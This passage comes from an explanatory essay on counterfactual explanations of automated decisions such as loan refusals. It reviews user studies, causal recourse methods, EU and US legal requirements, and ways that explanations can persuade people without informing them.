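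The loan example suggests why people might learn more from the closest case. "With an income of 47.5, the bank would have approved your loan" changes one feature and shows where the decision changes. "With an income of 55 and a debt of 8" describes a more typical successful applicant, but leaves the reader unsure whether both changes were necessary. Players of the alien game also had no experience of alien diets, so they couldn't benefit from seeing a realistic one, though a doctor might benefit from reading about a realistic counterfactual patient.

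People behave differently when they make counterfactuals themselves. In a study by Delaney and colleagues, for example, students corrected digits that a neural network had misread, with large edits instead of minimal ones. When the researchers ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, its average confidence in the right digit was 94% for the students' versions and between 33% and 66% for those generated by four counterfactual methods. The students' versions were also closer to what the network treated as typical examples.

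In the smaller test with sketches, the network had labelled one unfinished drawing of a pizza as a mushroom. People filled in the missing parts, apparently from their knowledge of what a pizza looks like, while the methods failed to produce a convincing pizza. In both tests, people added marks more often than they erased them.

Each person's edits were probably less typical than the comparison suggests, because Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edits of an image into a single picture before measuring them, and averaging tends to remove individual oddities. Two of the four methods scored better than the students on one measure of how well the pictures fitted the real data.

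These results don't contradict Kuhl's, because the students were showing what a correct digit looks like rather than helping someone learn where a model's decision changes.

### Giving people control

Software can also let people steer the search for counterfactuals, for example by keeping age fixed. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested whether this helps people learn. They gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model used five features, labelled only A to E. Only three of the features affected the output.

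All participants could choose from the same ten cases and press a button as often as they liked to get ten counterfactuals. The three groups differed only in whether and how the settings changed. These settings determined how readily the software changed each feature and whether it left some out. They stayed fixed for one group, the software varied them at random for another, and the third group adjusted them with sliders.

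| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets of counterfactuals requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds spent per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Tested understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

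People with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings and found the task harder and more frustrating, but understood the model no better. Random settings didn't improve understanding either, although the researchers had expected them to work best. People with fixed settings explored least and felt they understood the model best, but their test scores were about the same as the other groups'.

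Some earlier studies did find that interactive explanations helped. In a 2019 experiment by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, people understood a model of university admissions better when they could adjust the explanation with sliders. Kölmel and colleagues point out that in many such comparisons the interactive version also lets people discover more about the model. Their study gave every group the same opportunity to request counterfactuals, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of giving people control.

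With only about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The participants were also more technical than most non-experts. All were studying technical subjects, 30 of them computer science, and 45 said they had at least some knowledge of AI. People with less technical experience would probably not find the sliders any easier.

### Can automatic scores predict what people think?

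*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tests seven automatic scores on 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features changed |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance to the five nearest training cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other |
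| Oracle score | How strongly the model and a second, separately trained model both favour the new class |
| Trust score | How much nearer the counterfactual is to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class |
| Completeness | How much of the weight of the five most important features belongs to features that changed |

In the study, 167 participants each rated 12 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the five ratings into one measure of quality. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a clear correlation with this measure, at 0.31, so it could account for about a tenth of the variation. The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

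The pattern varied by subject. Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with some of the ratings for mushrooms (−0.38 to −0.64). Diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with some of the ratings for obesity (0.37 to 0.52). There were no clear correlations for heart disease. The researchers infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But on their rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, the preferences would be the opposite.

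The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations of the scores with five kinds of statistical model, and on average the predictions were worse than guessing the mean rating every time. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination explained a third of the variation, but it was the best of many attempts on only 25 explanations, so luck may have contributed.

The study was too small to rule out moderate correlations. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 and would often have missed one of 0.3. All the counterfactuals also came from a single method, and their average ratings differed little, which made any correlation with the scores harder to detect. A comparison that included some very bad explanations might have found stronger correlations. The results are still a good reason not to treat a better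 score as proof that people will find an explanation better.

### What people prefer

People's judgments of a counterfactual predict their satisfaction with it much better than the automatic scores do. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people, after excluding 10 other participants. In one counterfactual, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated their overall satisfaction and seven qualities of the explanations, and the seven quality ratings together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction.

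Satisfaction was most closely tied to how feasible people found the change and how strongly they believed it would bring about the promised result. A one-point rise in either, on a six-point scale, went with a rise of about 0.36 points in satisfaction. For completeness, the next strongest, the figure was 0.17. With the other qualities held constant, people who found the wording easier to understand were, if anything, slightly less satisfied.

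This doesn't prove that making an explanation more feasible would make people more satisfied by the same amount. The same people gave all the ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on everything. An explanation can also be false even if people believe the result it promises. For example, people might rate the false explanation "with a debt of 12" highly on both qualities.

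Feasibility differs from person to person. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, 20 crowd workers imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and chose between pairs of counterfactuals. They picked the one closer to the original application only 64% of the time. In the main study, 41 people first made 25 such choices, from which the researchers estimated how hard each person thought it was to change each feature. The researchers then measured distance as

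personal weight × change ÷ the feature's full range

and added up the results for all features. Suppose again that incomes range from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50. With equal weights, "income +7.5" has a distance of 0.075 and "debt −5" has a distance of 0.10, so the income change is closer. For an applicant who thinks debt is half as hard to change, the second distance falls to 0.05 and the debt change becomes closer.

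In a second session, participants chose the option closest by their own weights over the one closest by the ordinary measure 80% of the time. They chose an increase in income to a round figure like $5,500 about as often as one to $5,257.29. The researchers recruited participants partly through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and no one had a real loan at stake. The study did not test whether people understood the model better with the options they preferred.

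People sometimes prefer causal explanations to counterfactuals. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared the two for smart-home devices in a study with 17 people. In one example, a lamp is on in a room that somebody wanted to keep dark. A causal explanation identifies the rule that switched it on, and a counterfactual describes what would have kept it off. Participants found causal explanations simpler to read and preferred them when short of time, but they preferred counterfactuals when they had a problem to fix.

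Seventeen people are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes sense for loans. A list of changes can help a refused applicant but is of little use to an approved one. Delaney and colleagues note a similar pattern in Carrie Cai's drawing experiment, where explanations affected people's views of the classifier only when it had misidentified their drawing.

### What to put in the letter

The evidence favours giving a refused applicant a range. For our applicant, the bank could write, "With a debt of 15, we would have approved any income of 47.5 or more." This is true of the bank's formula, shows where the decision changes and doesn't suggest a false upper limit. If the bank used a tree ensemble, it could promise only a range that exact software had checked, and it should add that it might also approve values outside that range. A number line would make the range quicker to read.

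Before searching for a counterfactual, the bank could ask which figures the applicant would find easiest to change. Applicants would probably welcome the explanation more, and answering is less work than using a panel of sliders. If the result is counterintuitive, such as advice to borrow more, the letter should also explain why that change would lead the model to approve the loan.

For loan officers who need to learn the model's general behaviour, the case for ranges is much weaker. A bank could try training them with several close counterfactuals for each case, then test how well they predict the model's decisions on new applications without explanations. Their scores would be a better basis for choosing a format than their satisfaction or an automatic quality measure.

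## Can people safely act on a counterfactual explanation?

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a model and still be bad advice. In the earlier example, a chatbot rated a patient's risk of heart disease as high, and its explanation to the doctor was that a blood pressure of 110 would have changed the rating to low. Even if a test confirms that the rating would change, it doesn't show how much the patient would benefit from lowering his blood pressure. The model was trained on data from people whose blood pressure happened to be 110. Many of them probably also exercised more or ate better, and a drug that lowers the patient's blood pressure wouldn't change his exercise or diet.

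The model may even get the direction of an effect wrong. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals had treated those patients more intensively, so more of them survived. The explanation "If you had asthma, the model would have predicted a lower risk" would be true of such a model, but a doctor who relied on that explanation might send a patient with asthma home.

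### Do people mistake predictions for causes?

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether counterfactuals encourage this mistake. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

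The factors included plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree, and likely effects of one, such as renting a penthouse. For each factor, people rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would expect employees with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The first rating is about prediction and the second about cause, so a penthouse should score high on the first and low on the second.

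People who read the counterfactuals recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups, but their expectations about who earns more did not differ clearly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people thought would raise a salary, and not just what they thought went together with a high one. The effect was small, as a person's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. There was no effect for the degree or for the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already thought were worth recommending.

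A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first and added a warning for half of them. The warning said that AI systems learn correlations, which the explanations also describe, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it. With the warning, people who read counterfactuals gave weaker recommendations, about the same as those of people who saw only the prediction.

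The warning removed only part of the effect. In the pairwise tests in the 2022 preprint of the same paper, people who read both the counterfactuals and the warning still gave clearly higher ratings than people who had heard nothing about an AI. The prediction alone also made people in this experiment recommend the factors more strongly. The warning was more prominent than a line at the bottom of a bank's letter, because people saw it on its own page and again before they answered.

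We can't tell from these experiments whether counterfactuals are worse in this respect than other explanations. Tešić and Hahn did not include a group that saw feature weights. The people who saw only the prediction also knew less. The instructions told them they didn't know how important each factor was, while every counterfactual showed that changing one factor alone could change the prediction. Learning this in any other form might have had the same effect. People were also giving advice to a friend, so they may reasonably have assumed the system was offering useful suggestions.

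### What people read into an explanation

Readers can also draw false conclusions about the model itself. They may not realize that it can rely on features the counterfactual leaves out, or they may assume that the features the counterfactual mentions are the most important.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people go beyond an explanation in this way. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements. Each person saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. According to one counterfactual, the model would have predicted a low risk if the patient's glucose level had been 150 and their body mass index (BMI) 29.

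For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One could be judged from the explanation. For this patient, it might be that a BMI of 29 alone would have been enough, which is false because a note described the counterfactual as the smallest possible change. The correct answer for the other statement, for example that glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven measurements, was "cannot infer".

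| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how two features affect the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Overall importance of each feature | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself (a formula or tree) | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from Xuan and colleagues' regression results. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. So people recognised the limits of counterfactuals more often than those of the other explanations, but only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Most accepted or rejected a claim about importance that the counterfactual couldn't support.

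Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best also mislead them most. The results in the table fit this conclusion, but four kinds of explanation are too few to establish a general rule. People who misjudged what an explanation left open were more confident than people who judged it correctly, although this difference was not clear for counterfactuals.

The 53% may underestimate how well people understood the counterfactuals. Participants could judge the statements about the counterfactuals only by trusting the note that no smaller change would work. But FACE, the software that produced them, looks for realistic cases that a person could reach through other realistic cases. It doesn't guarantee the smallest change, so a careful reader who answered "cannot infer" might have been right. A bank should state the limits of its explanation, for example by adding, "Your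 income also affected this decision." Xuan and colleagues suggest stating limits too, along with combining different kinds of explanation.

### When the advice stops working

Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a different decision. Our applicant might understand the bank's letter, spend two years reducing a debt of 15 thousand to 10 thousand, and apply again with a score of exactly 1.0. If the bank has since raised its threshold to 1.05, it will refuse the loan again, because the applicant would now need a debt of about 9.2 thousand. Retraining the model can have the same effect, as the invalidation rates reported earlier show.

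*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, 2020) identifies four assumptions that counterfactual advice relies on, all of which can fail for our applicant.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Changing a feature corresponds to an action in the real world | A job that pays 7.5 thousand more requires a car, and the car adds 4 thousand of debt |
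| Data about other applicants show how hard each change is | Incomes vary widely, so the software treats a large raise as a small change |
| The advice affects only this decision | The applicant pays off the debt with money saved for a deposit on a flat |
| The model stays the same, moving further in the recommended direction never hurts, and the only outcomes are "yes" and "no" | The bank raises its threshold, or approves the loan at an interest rate that the applicant can't afford |

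In the first case, the applicant's income rises to 47.5, as recommended in the counterfactual, but the debt also rises, to 19. The score is now 0.76, and the bank still refuses the loan. The counterfactual was true, but it described an applicant with an income of 47.5 and a debt of 15, and this applicant had no way to reach that combination.

Software like that of Ustun and colleagues can exclude changes that are impossible for everyone, but some changes are impossible only for certain people. Someone who can't work because of a disability may have no way to raise their income, and the lender's data might not show this. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that a lender would have to learn much more about people's lives to give them suitable advice, so an explanation meant to respect their autonomy could intrude on their privacy. They also note that choosing which features to mention gives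 the lender considerable power over applicants.

Researchers have responded to the first assumption with methods that search for actions instead of feature values. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera set out this approach in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). It needs a causal model, a set of equations that describe how a change in one feature affects the others. Suppose that people with higher incomes pay off more of their debts, according to the equation

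debt = 20 − 0.4 × income + personal remainder

The remainder stands for everything else that affects a person's debt. The software then works in three steps:

1. It calculates the applicant's remainder. With an income of 40, the first two terms give a debt of 4. The real debt is 15, so the remainder is 11.
2. It tries an action, such as raising income to 44.7, and keeps the remainder at 11.
3. It calculates what follows. The debt falls to about 13.1, and the score reaches 1.0.

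An ordinary counterfactual that changes only income requires an increase of 7.5 thousand. The causal method requires an increase of 4.7 thousand, because it accounts for the debt the applicant would pay off with the extra money. It can also show people side effects like the car loan, if the equations include them.

This approach depends on somebody supplying the right equations. If an extra 1,000 of income actually reduces debt by only 200, the applicant who follows this advice scores 0.94 and is refused again. In a 2020 paper, Karimi, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee recourse without the true equations. They proposed looking for actions that will probably succeed, given the uncertainty about the equations, but that probability still depends on assumptions about how people's finances work.

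Even with perfect equations, an applicant could get the bank's formula to approve a loan without becoming more likely to repay it, for example by moving 5 thousand of debt into a relative's name for a month. Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup argued in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023) that software should recommend only actions that improve the real outcome, which here is repayment. This would protect the applicant from taking on a loan they can't afford. It should also keep the advice valid for longer, since a bank that notices people gaming its formula has a reason to change it.

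None of these methods can stop a bank from changing its threshold for business reasons. A simpler remedy would be for the bank to promise, "If you apply again within 12 months with a debt of 10 or less and an income of at least 40, we will approve this loan." The bank would then bear the risk of changing its model and have a good reason to check that the advice was sound before sending it.

### Judges who set counterfactuals aside

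Some people want to contest a decision rather than meet the model's requirements, so it matters how the person reviewing it responds to a counterfactual. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of this with eight sitting judges in two US states. All of them already used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk that they will miss a court hearing or be arrested again if released before trial. Courts convert the scores into a recommendation, from simple release to much stricter conditions.

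The judges read realistic but invented cases and explained their reasoning aloud as they decided each one. The researchers then showed them every single change to the defendant's record that would have altered the recommendation, such as one fewer missed hearing, and asked whether they wanted to revise their decision. Judges completed an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour.

The first four judges thought that the defendant's record had really changed. One wanted to know what the new pending charge was. Others were confused because some changes would make the recommendation stricter and others would make it more lenient, and these couldn't both be true of the same defendant. The researchers then gave the other four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals were and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea correctly, but they made the same mistake when they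 reviewed the cases.

Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them. They said they had to decide about the actual defendant, and nothing about that person had changed. Yacoby and colleagues had hoped that judges would use the counterfactuals to see how sensitive the tool was to small differences, and perhaps trust it less if one old missed hearing could change its recommendation.

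Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was part of the reason. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if somebody had acted differently, whereas the counterfactuals in the study were about how a tool would have scored someone with a different past. The study didn't test this explanation and had no comparison group without legal training.

One judge did see a use for the counterfactuals. If a single factor moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would ask why the tool was so sensitive to it. The judge also imagined a defendant who had missed court more than two years earlier but had since completed treatment. Knowing how much the old absences affected the recommendation would help the judge adjust for them.

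The study used only eight judges and invented cases, so it can't show how often judges in general would react this way. It also gave counterfactuals little chance to change decisions, because several judges said they paid little attention to the tool. The initial misunderstanding is still worrying, because a judge who mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one could detain somebody over it. Yacoby and colleagues say this would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

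The judges' reaction suggests that someone contesting a decision needs to support a counterfactual with an argument. If an applicant's debt really is 15, knowing that the bank would have approved the loan with a debt of 10 gives a reviewer no reason to change the decision. But if the bank refused the loan because of a debt that the applicant paid off last year, the applicant can point out the error and use the counterfactual to show that it affected the outcome.

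### What European law requires

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, apply to our applicant. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make them in some cases, for example if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed. In those two cases, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

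In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that these rules give people a right to an explanation, a right that was still in dispute when Wachter and colleagues wrote. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The firm that made the assessment told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

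The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is very close to the definition of a counterfactual explanation.

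I would be wrong to read this as approval of any counterfactual on its own.

The Court left the decision to the Austrian court and said only, in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The statement "With a debt of 10, the bank would have approved your loan" doesn't reveal that the bank also used the applicant's income, so it probably isn't enough by itself. A letter that listed the data used and gave a counterfactual for each feature would be much more likely to be enough. The counterfactuals would also have to be valid, since a false one can't describe the procedure the bank applied.

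A company can't avoid the duty just by claiming its model is a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a court or the data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can also help someone whose loan officer relied on a model. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already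 provide the same right.

A counterfactual alone would not satisfy Article 86, because it doesn't explain the system's role. Our applicant would still not know whether the formula's result was final or a loan officer could have overruled it. The counterfactual could help explain the "main elements" of the decision if the bank also named the other features that mattered. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

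The date from which Article 86 applies is unclear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. But the amended timetable, copied in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only certain sections of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. On that wording, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could object that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk yet, and a court may have to settle the question.

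### What US lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Writing only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

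The official commentary on the regulation requires less detail than a counterfactual gives. A lender may cite "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. Our applicant could therefore receive a lawful notice that gave "income" and "debt" as reasons but did not say what figures would have been enough.

The commentary is stricter in another respect, because the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender may find these reasons by, for example, comparing the applicant's points on each feature with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people have an average income of 46 and an average debt of 14. They get 1.84 points for income and lose 0.84 for debt, while our applicant gets 1.60 and loses 0.90. The applicant is 0.24 points behind on income and only 0.06 behind on debt, so income is the main reason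 for the refusal. "With a debt of 10, we would have approved your loan" would be true and might be the most useful advice for this applicant, but a notice that gave only this reason would omit income, the reason the law most clearly requires.

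## When does an explanation inform, and when does it only persuade?

An informative explanation helps readers predict the model's output, and raises their trust in an output only when it is correct. A merely persuasive explanation makes them trust or follow the model more whether it is right or wrong. Both kinds can be clear, polite and detailed, so researchers have to test how an explanation affects readers to tell which kind it is.

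### Three tests

Suppose a bank's loan officers see the model's recommendations on 100 applications and either follow or overrule each one. The model is right about 80 applications and wrong about 20. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Explanation | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 |
| Merely persuasive | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
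| Informative | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |

The first test is to compare how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. Both explanations make the officers follow good recommendations more often, but the persuasive one also makes them follow bad ones more often, which is called over-reliance. This is easy to miss in the total number of correct decisions, which rises from 62 to 74 even though the officers are no better at spotting mistakes. If the model were right about only 40 of the 100 applications, the same persuasion would reduce correct decisions from 46 to 42.

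*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 people. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including incorrect ones, yet people and AI together did better than the AI alone. In another study it describes, with 72 people, trust rose with the AI's confidence scores. An informative signal should affect trust this way, provided that the AI is right more often when its confidence is higher.

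The second test is a simulation test, in which people predict the model's output after the explanation is taken away. Without this test, researchers could mistake extra reliance for understanding. In the house-price experiment, range counterfactuals increased reliance but didn't clearly improve predictions. Passing this test doesn't guarantee passing the first, because people who can predict a model may still miss its mistakes.

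The third test adds a group that reads an empty explanation, such as "Our system carefully assessed all the relevant information." If this group follows the model as often as the group that reads a real counterfactual, the counterfactual's content probably didn't cause the change in behaviour. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) cites an experiment on detecting deception in which even randomly chosen explanations increased trust. In a study of 60 people by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well a system performed. Because empty explanations can also affect people, researchers need another group that gets no explanation.

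These tests should record what people do as well as what they say. Röber and colleagues note that critics consider trust questionnaires unreliable, open to bias and easy to misread. In the drink-driving experiment, counterfactuals received the highest trust scores, but people who read them were only slightly better at predicting the app's decisions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, and the ratings fell once people had to explain how these worked or apply what they knew. The illusion is stronger for how things work than for facts (such as the names of capitals) or procedures (such as baking).

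Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They confuse knowing the names of the parts with knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, so they don't notice what is missing from theirs. They also get little practice explaining complicated things.

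A counterfactual could easily encourage the second mistake. Our applicant has read that the bank would have approved the loan with a debt of 10, and so knows that debt matters and what figure would have been enough. This may feel like knowing how the bank decides. But the applicant would have to guess whether the bank would lend to somebody with an income of 60 and a debt of 24. (It wouldn't, because the score is 0.96.)

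Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants explored a table of loan requests, coloured to show how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could also enter details for an imaginary borrower and see the prediction. They then wrote down how the model worked, took an eight-question test and saw their results. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

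| Rating after | 107 crowd workers | 40 supervised participants |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | Not asked |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The crowd workers answered an average of 2.7 questions correctly and the supervised group 2.9, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought. The supervised participants, who spent more than twice as long exploring the table, became less confident when they had to put their understanding into words. The crowd workers' confidence ratings hardly changed until they saw their results.

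That last fall is weaker evidence of an illusion, because most people would probably lower their rating after getting five out of eight questions wrong. The crowd workers also rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, so the explanations can't have caused all of their overconfidence. A group that took the same test without explanations would have helped to show how much the explanations did cause. The study used feature weights, so it doesn't show how strong the illusion is for counterfactuals. The insulin experiment is more relevant to counterfactuals, because it found a similar gap with contrastive rules.

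### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Readers who can't judge an answer may judge its explanation instead, so a deceptive explanation can mislead them. Fan and colleagues studied this with 205 people recruited from a US university and a crowd-work site. Each person saw 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether they based the rating mainly on the explanation, their own knowledge, their general trust in AI or something else.

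| Main source of the rating | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Share of ratings, right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

When people credited the explanation, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, so the explanations failed the first test. Across all ratings, including those where people didn't credit the explanation, they trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones.

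People also named the source of their trust after seeing the answer, and somebody who noticed a mistake would naturally credit their own knowledge. The ratings credited to the explanation would then come mostly from people who hadn't noticed a mistake. The difference between the table's two rows therefore doesn't prove that paying attention to explanations makes people worse at spotting errors.

Every question came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added. People might have trusted the wrong answers just as much without them. One of the styles of reasoning, a plain statement that the model had chosen the answer, was the closest thing to a control. In biology, medicine and the physical sciences, the more elaborate styles earned about as much trust as this one.

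The study also measured trust only through ratings, although Fan and colleagues describe this as a measure of behaviour. Participants didn't have to answer the questions themselves or risk anything on the AI's answer. The AI was also wrong three times out of four, unlike most systems people use. Average trust declined slightly over the 40 questions and might have stayed higher with an AI that was usually right.

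On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in health sciences (5.10 against 4.76) and business (5.07 against 4.56). In politics and history, mathematics, and social sciences and law, they trusted wrong answers at least one point less than right ones.

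People most consistently trusted explanations with citations or statistics, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or emotional appeals. Fan and colleagues conclude that the most persuasive explanations resembled expert communication. They suggest that software should check every figure and citation against a source and mark each one as verified or unverifiable, but they didn't test this.

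Counterfactual framing doesn't seem to have been especially persuasive. An example was telling an investor that the model would have recommended a bond fund if the client had wanted less risk. Fan and colleagues single out analogies and lists of relevant features as earning more trust in subjects that call for judgement. One combination of a counterfactual with a formal proof was among the ten least persuasive combinations. However, there were 126 possible combinations, with an average of about 49 ratings each for wrong answers, so luck may have affected the ranking.

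These counterfactuals also differ from the ones a bank would send. A language model wrote them as a style of argument, and the study didn't check whether any model would have changed its answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a valid counterfactual would be.

The gap between trust in right and wrong answers was smallest among younger and less educated people. It was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 for those aged 65 or over, though the older group was small. It was 0.19 for people with little formal education or only some college, and 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree.

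Fan and colleagues also describe people who already trusted AI strongly as especially vulnerable, because they trusted wrong answers more than other groups did. But this group rated their trust in right answers at 5.78 and in wrong answers at 4.61. That gap of 1.17 was the largest of any trust group, so they distinguished right from wrong answers best, even though they were too trusting overall. A warning to trust AI less might help them, whereas the youngest readers need help telling good answers from bad ones.

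### A summary that misled by omission

An explanation can also mislead people without supporting a wrong answer. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave 47 law students summaries of a model that labels defendants as risky or safe to release on bail. They call these participants domain experts, but 31 claimed only some familiarity with bail decisions.

The students first said which facts such a model should and shouldn't use. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to consider previous jail time and missed court hearings. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite of what the students wanted. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three summaries and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

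| What students saw | How often it matched the model's output | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail and court history but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The last two summaries matched the model almost perfectly but hid what the students most objected to. This was possible because other facts in the records are correlated with race and gender. If everyone in one district belonged to the same ethnic group and nobody elsewhere did, a rule about the district would give the same result as a rule about ethnicity for every real applicant. Matching the model's outputs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation shows what the model relies on.

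An auditor could reveal the difference with a counterfactual test, changing only a defendant's race and running the model again. If the output changed, the auditor would know that the summary had left out something important. A dishonest owner can also interfere with counterfactual searches, as the manipulated crime-prediction model showed, but a direct check of a particular change is harder to evade.

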